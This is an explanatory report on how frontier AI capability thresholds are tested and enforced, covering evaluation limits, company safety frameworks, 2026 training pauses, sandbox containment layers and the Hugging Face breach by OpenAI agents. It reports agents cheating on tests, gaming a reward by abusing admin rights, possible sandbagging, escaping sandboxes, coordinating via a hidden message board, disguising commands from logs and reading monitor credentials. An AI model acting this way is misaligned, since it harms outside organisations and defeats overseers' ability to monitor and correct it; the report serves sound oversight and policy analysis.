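The cap on tokens can determine whether a test finds that a model has crossed a red line. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the line were set at 10%, the model would cross it only with the larger budget. A well-funded attacker would not be bound by the evaluators' cap. AISI therefore suggests plotting success against budget to see whether more tokens would still help. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its three successes in ten probably understate what it could do there. The pattern may be weaker outside hacking, since AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens don't help with all software tasks.

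Most developers of frontier models could afford to run many long attempts. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a hundred attempts at each of fifty tasks would cost about $50,000.

Another problem is that the tasks soon become too easy as elicitation improves. In AISI's separate set of shorter hacking tasks, only six take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap that low because, without it, models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. When a model reaches a test's maximum score, the result can still show that it has crossed a low line, but can't rule out that it has crossed a high one too.

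METR ran into the same difficulty with software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to set an upper bound. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR had by then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this leave room to measure further improvement, but people have to score the answers,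 which is slower than automatic scoring.

### When the score depends on how testers treat cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

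METR's result varied by a factor of more than twenty depending on how it scored those attempts. The last column below compares each result with a hypothetical red line at 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Compared with a line at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
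| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Impossible to tell |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably | Over |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success may overstate that ability, because finding a leaked answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The best treatment also depends on the danger in question, since breaking into the test environment is itself evidence of hacking skill.

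METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement that the time horizon did little to support. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR writes that their review did not change its conclusions.

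### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators want a model to behave in a test as it would in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

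The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they know someone is watching. Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is what a model believes the test is for. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a further experiment, telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their scores a lot, and telling them the wrong one lowered them a lot.

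A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher who posts as peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment. The result also may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line named behaviour as the thing being measured, which gave the model a strong hint about the purpose.

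These experiments test how models behave, but most red lines during development concern what models can do. The main danger in testing ability is that a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic treats this as a possibility in its 2026 risk report. People might instruct a model to underperform, or the model might do so by itself, for example to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce how closely it is monitored. Anthropic also acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

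No test score can rule out that a model is hiding an ability, since a model that hides it well gets the same score as one that lacks it. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. It would be more concerned if future models showed far less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI monitors its models in training and real use, and runs other AI agents as auditors to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such checks can expose bad behaviour that a fixed test would miss, but they can't reveal an ability that the model never uses.

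### What stronger evidence costs

Even if a test is well run and the model doesn't underperform on purpose, the score may be weak evidence about real harm. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. On AI research, the commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what models can do in practice, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messy everyday work.

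Biology offers the best evidence on this gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI models did better on on-screen tasks than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. But a would-be attacker also has to work with living cells, which no on-screen test covers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that directly with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group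 a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If a red line were set at a doubling, this trial would not show whether the models had crossed it.

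The main reason is that so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

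The trial still makes a very large benefit for novices using those models look unlikely. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and an analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. But 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, so more practised users might have gained more. The trial also included no experts, and nobody had to carry out the whole process.

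The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR (2026) post on its lessons. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Its cost is comparable to that of some biology benchmarks, and a shortage of skilled staff is the bigger obstacle, according to the post. Even a clear result would not settle the level of risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

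### When nobody can rule out a crossing

A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a line may act only after harm has occurred. It can instead treat the line as crossed unless tests rule that out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies followed this reasoning in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

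The case for the rule is that mistakes in the two directions have different costs. Let q be the probability that a model is over the line, M the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when

q × M > (1 − q) × F.

If a missed crossing would be 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever q is above about 2%.

However, safe models will often fail the test. Suppose again that the line is one success in ten attempts, and that a model's true success rate is 3%. Evaluators clear a model only if a model exactly on the line would score that low at most 5% of the time.

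| Attempts | Most successes that still clear a model | Chance of a false alarm for the 3% model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None, since even ten failures are not enough | 100% |
| 29 | 0 | 59% |
| 100 | 4 | 18% |

More testing therefore makes the rule easier to follow, and the developer has a reason to fund better tests because it bears the consequences of false alarms. But extra attempts reduce only errors due to chance. They don't help when the tasks are too easy or the model may be sandbagging.

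The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company must do when a line is crossed. If it must add filters on biology questions, a false alarm means that scientists get refusals from a model that was never dangerous. If it must halt development, the harm is far greater, and people inside the company will press harder for an exception. The biology trial suggests that some of the alarms in 2025 may have been false, but it was too small to establish that.

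As models reach the ceiling of existing tests, the rule could also apply to every new model, including many safe ones. Evaluators can then clear a model only on other grounds, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol using other benchmarks and the general trend. A developer that adopts the rule should therefore specify in advance which kinds of evidence can clear a model, so that nobody searches for favourable evidence after a test fails to rule out a crossing.

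## What do developers do when a line is crossed?

When a model crosses a capability threshold, most company policies require the developer to add safeguards, and to stop only if it can't put them in place. The Seoul commitments set this pattern and left each signatory to choose its own thresholds. A slightly earlier UK government paper had already described companies setting thresholds and safeguards in advance, and being ready to pause if the safeguards were missing.

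### What the policies require

METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six do both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI, for example, commit to holding back a release in some circumstances but set no conditions for halting development.

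The difference matters because a duty tied to release has no effect on a model that only the company's own staff use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has both kinds of duty, attached to two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI needs only appropriate security controls while developing it, but before release must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must then have the safeguards "even during the development of the covered system, irrespective of deployment plans", and must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

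In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown security holes of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

The weak point in these rules is the phrase "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the 2025 version has a more sensible structure than the previous one, but that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. If a model refuses nine harmful requests in ten, OpenAI can decide for itself whether that is enough.

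Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the one METR compared, they cover misuse, AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, Google reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. Meta says more bluntly that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development".

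These policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet this requirement, and the document also serves as the company's public summary under the EU's code of practice. It contains the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond current law, according to OpenAI (2026). A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce. The EU code also requires signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

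On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring training and deployment together, but gave no date. It appears not to have published the new version by late November, and on 5 November it was still using the High and Critical ratings (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). It has described some new practices, however. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

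### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, the policy had paired each capability threshold with required safeguards and set conditions for halting development if the safeguards weren't ready. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

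Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, in force from 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on its models' risks.

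Anthropic argues that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race on, according to The Next Web's summary in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. This assumes that the company that stops is more careful than those that continue, and that its stopping doesn't persuade any of them to slow down. If both assumptions hold, a pause lets less careful developers take the lead and leaves the most dangerous models to them.

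A critic can reply that the new condition lets Anthropic carry on in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners and the pledge matters most. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Its rivals can use the same argument, each correctly pointing out that the others have not stopped.

A defender can answer that a promise the company would break under pressure is worse than none, because outsiders might rely on it. That is a fair reason to change the text, but it doesn't show that pausing is futile. Competition from rivals is also a much stronger argument against an indefinite halt than against a short one. If two companies are six months apart, a two-week pause changes little. OpenAI halted parts of its training twice in 2026 and still released its most capable model that year, which suggests that at least short pauses are practical.

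### The stops of 2026

OpenAI described its first stops in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) and *Path to Astra* (1 September). This table gives the sequence, including the stops that followed in the autumn.

| Start | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
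|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Jobs resumed one at a time as OpenAI found them safe |
| After the break-in | The same break-in | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, during which OpenAI strengthened its research environments and monitoring |
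| 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Jobs resumed as they met the controls; many were still paused on 18 August |
| By 18 August | The break-in and the results on Astra | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed flaws found in testing |
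| By late September | GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed internal safety tests | The planned release of that model | OpenAI still described the model as held back on 18 November |

None of these was a complete halt. Fortune (2026) noted in August that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. The first step, in July, applied to using models rather than training them. OpenAI cut off the research jobs most able to reach outside systems. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of job separately.

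The stop of 7 August followed from OpenAI's conclusion the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI based this conclusion on several days of evaluations and the opinions of experts, and did not wait for proof before acting. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Work that already met the stricter controls could continue.

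By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical, a rating no model had received before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known security holes. Because the model might have seen those holes in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 holes that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown holes. In separate work with human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

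The same post announced that OpenAI would release Astra soon, because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The release began on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers would at first get its advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI supported its judgement with two main results:

- In tests with prompts designed to get round its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
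- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests. Astra never did.

The first result means about one request in twelve got past the model itself, so safety depends on the filters and account checks around it. The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and Astra may have detected that it was being tested. The framework contains no figure that outsiders could compare either result with.

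As one of its conditions for restarting training, OpenAI redesigned its research network in August so that one compromised job or service would not, by itself, let a model reach the internet. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, a model in training still got limited internet access through a configuration error. The new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

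OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company ended its September pause on 1 October, after 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws that the company then fixed. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may exist.

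News of the restart spread slowly. In late November, when OpenAI cited the pause as an example of what it gives up for safety, the news site TechCrunch still asked whether the pause was over, Infocom reports.

Outside checks on OpenAI's repairs were limited too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

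OpenAI also withheld a finished model. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Yet on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security holes, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 holes in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI rated this model Critical as well. In practice, then, a Critical rating has meant tighter controls on access but has not prevented release.

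Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. According to Infocom, the company said the decision was independent of any security incidents. The delay is unusual because it came early in development and did not follow a breach. But it had a fixed length and no stated safety test for resuming, so outsiders cannot tell what it achieved.

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The three posts from August and September attribute the stops to the company without naming a person or body. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI adds that the advisory group "may" review its decisions at each stage, which is weaker than a requirement.

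Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind these decisions. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Thresholds, incidents or discretion?

A written threshold caused a stop only if the developer would have carried on without it. The pause of 7 August is the only clear candidate. OpenAI had a test result that might have reached a threshold, and a rule requiring safeguards during development. It paused within a day, although Astra had not been involved in any break-in.

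Even in this case, the threshold may not have been necessary. OpenAI was already tightening its security after the break-in at Hugging Face and might have restricted its most capable model anyway. But the threshold probably made the stop quicker and more public, and it gave staff who wanted to slow down a rule to point to. A red line should have these effects.

Incidents caused both the two-week RL pause and the September pause. The September pause covered RL training and internal use of frontier models in general, so it was broader than the August stop, which covered only work on Astra that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI paused in September because a barrier had failed, and no model had to cross a capability threshold first.

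OpenAI's thresholds did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The company required full safeguards during development only for models it rated Critical. Astra was the first model to get that rating, so the requirement did not apply to the models behind the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The threshold was therefore too high, or the requirements below it were too weak.

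OpenAI has since added what amounts to a lower line by requiring its new monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. This burden may explain why a company would not have monitored everything earlier, but it is small compared with stopping a major training run.

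GPT-6.1 Astra fits the scheme less well. The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of its thresholds directly measures whether a model exceeds its authority, which is a behaviour rather than a capability. The framework may still have played a part, because OpenAI interprets it as requiring protection against a Critical model's own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. OpenAI must still judge how often a model can exceed its authority before it has to be withheld. By Anthropic's description, its six-week delay was also discretionary.

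In every case, the companies had discretion over how much to stop and when to restart. After the break-in, OpenAI wrote many of the conditions for restarting during the pause. It could hardly have known all of them beforehand, since it was still learning how its barriers had failed. But conditions written during a pause are open to the motivated reasoning that a bright line guards against.

Counting only pauses can also understate the effect of thresholds, because they can prompt developers to prepare without stopping. In June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching High capability in biology, the company expanded its testing and added security controls, and did not need to pause. A threshold that works well may lead to many such preparations and few pauses.

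### The charge of moving goalposts

Critics of voluntary policies suspect that companies will relax their thresholds as soon as they become a burden. Anthropic's change in February is the clearest example. Critics can also point to OpenAI, which announced a rewrite of its framework eleven days after conceding that a model might be Critical. The 2025 version of the framework already allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although the company must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

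OpenAI also no longer has to grade the risk that remains after safeguards, which makes its judgement harder to dispute. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it could release a model only if that remaining risk was "medium" or below. The 2025 rating instead describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied. OpenAI released a model rated Critical in 2026, but this doesn't by itself show that the release rules have loosened, because a highly capable model with excellent safeguards might have passed under either version.

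The defence of revising these frameworks is that nobody could have drafted good thresholds in 2023. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from that year, before any model had come near the abilities it described. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates, and OpenAI called its first version a "living document". An unchanged framework would have kept the gap that allowed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's changes since then have mostly added duties, including wider monitoring, stricter isolation and a safety review at each stage. It added these duties during an expensive delay, so it was not changing the rules in its own favour.

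This defence works less well for Anthropic. The company's stated reason was its rivals' behaviour, not new evidence that its models were less dangerous or its safeguards better. It may be right about its rivals, but a threshold that depends on what they do no longer marks a level of danger.

Whether a developer revises a rule honestly depends on the direction, reason and timing of the change. A developer could make all three easier to check by keeping the old rule in force for any model already in training, and by publishing the new rule together with what the old one would have required. OpenAI, for example, resumed frontier training on 1 October under requirements it had partly worked out during its pauses. Until it publishes the revised framework, outsiders cannot tell which of those requirements will bind it next time.

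## How are models contained during training and testing?

When an agent works on a training task, its weights usually run on one group of machines, while a sandbox on another group carries out the commands in the text it produces. Developers therefore have to protect the outside world from those commands and stop anyone from copying the weights.

### The layers from the inside out

The innermost layer restricts privileges, so that a program can open only certain files and start only certain other programs. This prevents an agent from changing the computer it works on or tampering with the test, but only if engineers have set the right permissions on every tool they give it. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes a training task in which they had not set the right permissions. The agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the page offered no way to set the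 time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time stamp. The training process rewarded this, which can make similar behaviour more likely.

The restricted program runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. Even an agent that takes full control of its virtual machine should be unable to reach the physical computer or the other agents on it. This assumes that the software running the virtual machines has no exploitable flaw, and that the machines can't influence one another through shared hardware. Neither assumption held when OpenAI had agents attack its research environment in the autumn. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to signal to one another through a shared processor.

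A network perimeter determines which addresses a whole cluster of machines can reach. It stops agents from attacking outsiders, sending data out or looking up answers. But its protection depends on the services that engineers let through it. OpenAI's agents needed to install software packages, so the company gave them an internal server that fetched packages from the internet. The agents had no internet connection of their own, and this server became their main way out in July.

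Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that one system uses to recognise another. If each one gives limited access and expires quickly, an intruder who gets past the other layers still can't go far. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes an earlier OpenAI design that gave researchers time-limited access and required several people to approve changes to infrastructure. The method depends on nobody sharing keys widely or leaving them exposed. But many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the package server, and agents used it to gain administrator access. Strangers had also left keys on the public internet, outside OpenAI's control, and agents found 14 that worked at Hugging Face.

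The weights need their own protection, such as encryption and strict limits on who can read them. OpenAI explained in an earlier post on secure infrastructure that researchers can't train a model unless its weights are on research machines, which attackers can then target. To protect the weights, the company must also know where every copy is. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later it shut down another checkpoint it had since identified from the same family.

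### Realism against isolation

A good test of hacking skill needs realistic software, working tools and plenty of time. Evaluators also switch off safety filters to elicit everything a model can do. Each of these choices makes containment harder.

Training has the same problem on a larger scale. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explains that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments. Any of those changes can open a gap in containment. An alternative is an air gap, meaning no physical connection to the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for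 a company that did this alone.

Isolation can also give an agent a reason to try to get past the barrier. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents. It couldn't open the links because it had no internet access, so the task was impossible. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to reach the internet through the package server. It failed, but other agents succeeded later that month.

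OpenAI found the same pattern in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July incident. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Developers could remove impossible tasks, but impossible hacking tasks are often hard to tell from very difficult ones. OpenAI has begun rewarding models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

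### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model of similar size. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, but it intended the agents in this test to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safety filters, and its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

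The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts, and the times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents find the notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team sees both the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
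| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server. A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable. OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the server and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shares them. |
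| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to investigate. Agents gain administrator control of one of its research clusters. Staff start stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running. |
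| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

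The message board mattered because it let agents combine partial successes, which can defeat a barrier strong enough to stop agents working alone. As an invented example, suppose an escape requires finding three separate flaws, and each agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding any given one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three. If 20,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. If they share their discoveries, a different agent can find each flaw, and an escape is practically certain.

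The attack did not help the agents in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring program.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or clearly unethical, and some of those declined to take part. One agent hesitated but proceeded after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few tried to block the transfer of private data, but the refusals did not stop the other agents.

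Once agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

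Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The alert at OpenAI on 19 July was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Staff linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

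OpenAI had to do more than stop the test to end the incident. Staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, closed the message board and at first blocked all outbound network access from the research jobs. They later removed the package server from that environment. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model.

In the hours between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. The tool was therefore no longer independent of the agents, a kind of failure that chemical engineers try to prevent in their own safety systems.

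OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had the most important information, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it already knew about the incident.

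The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it ran. OpenAI says the tampering it observed never affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but a developer can't investigate an incident well if agents can alter the records of it.

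### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Engadget mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's models but gives no details.

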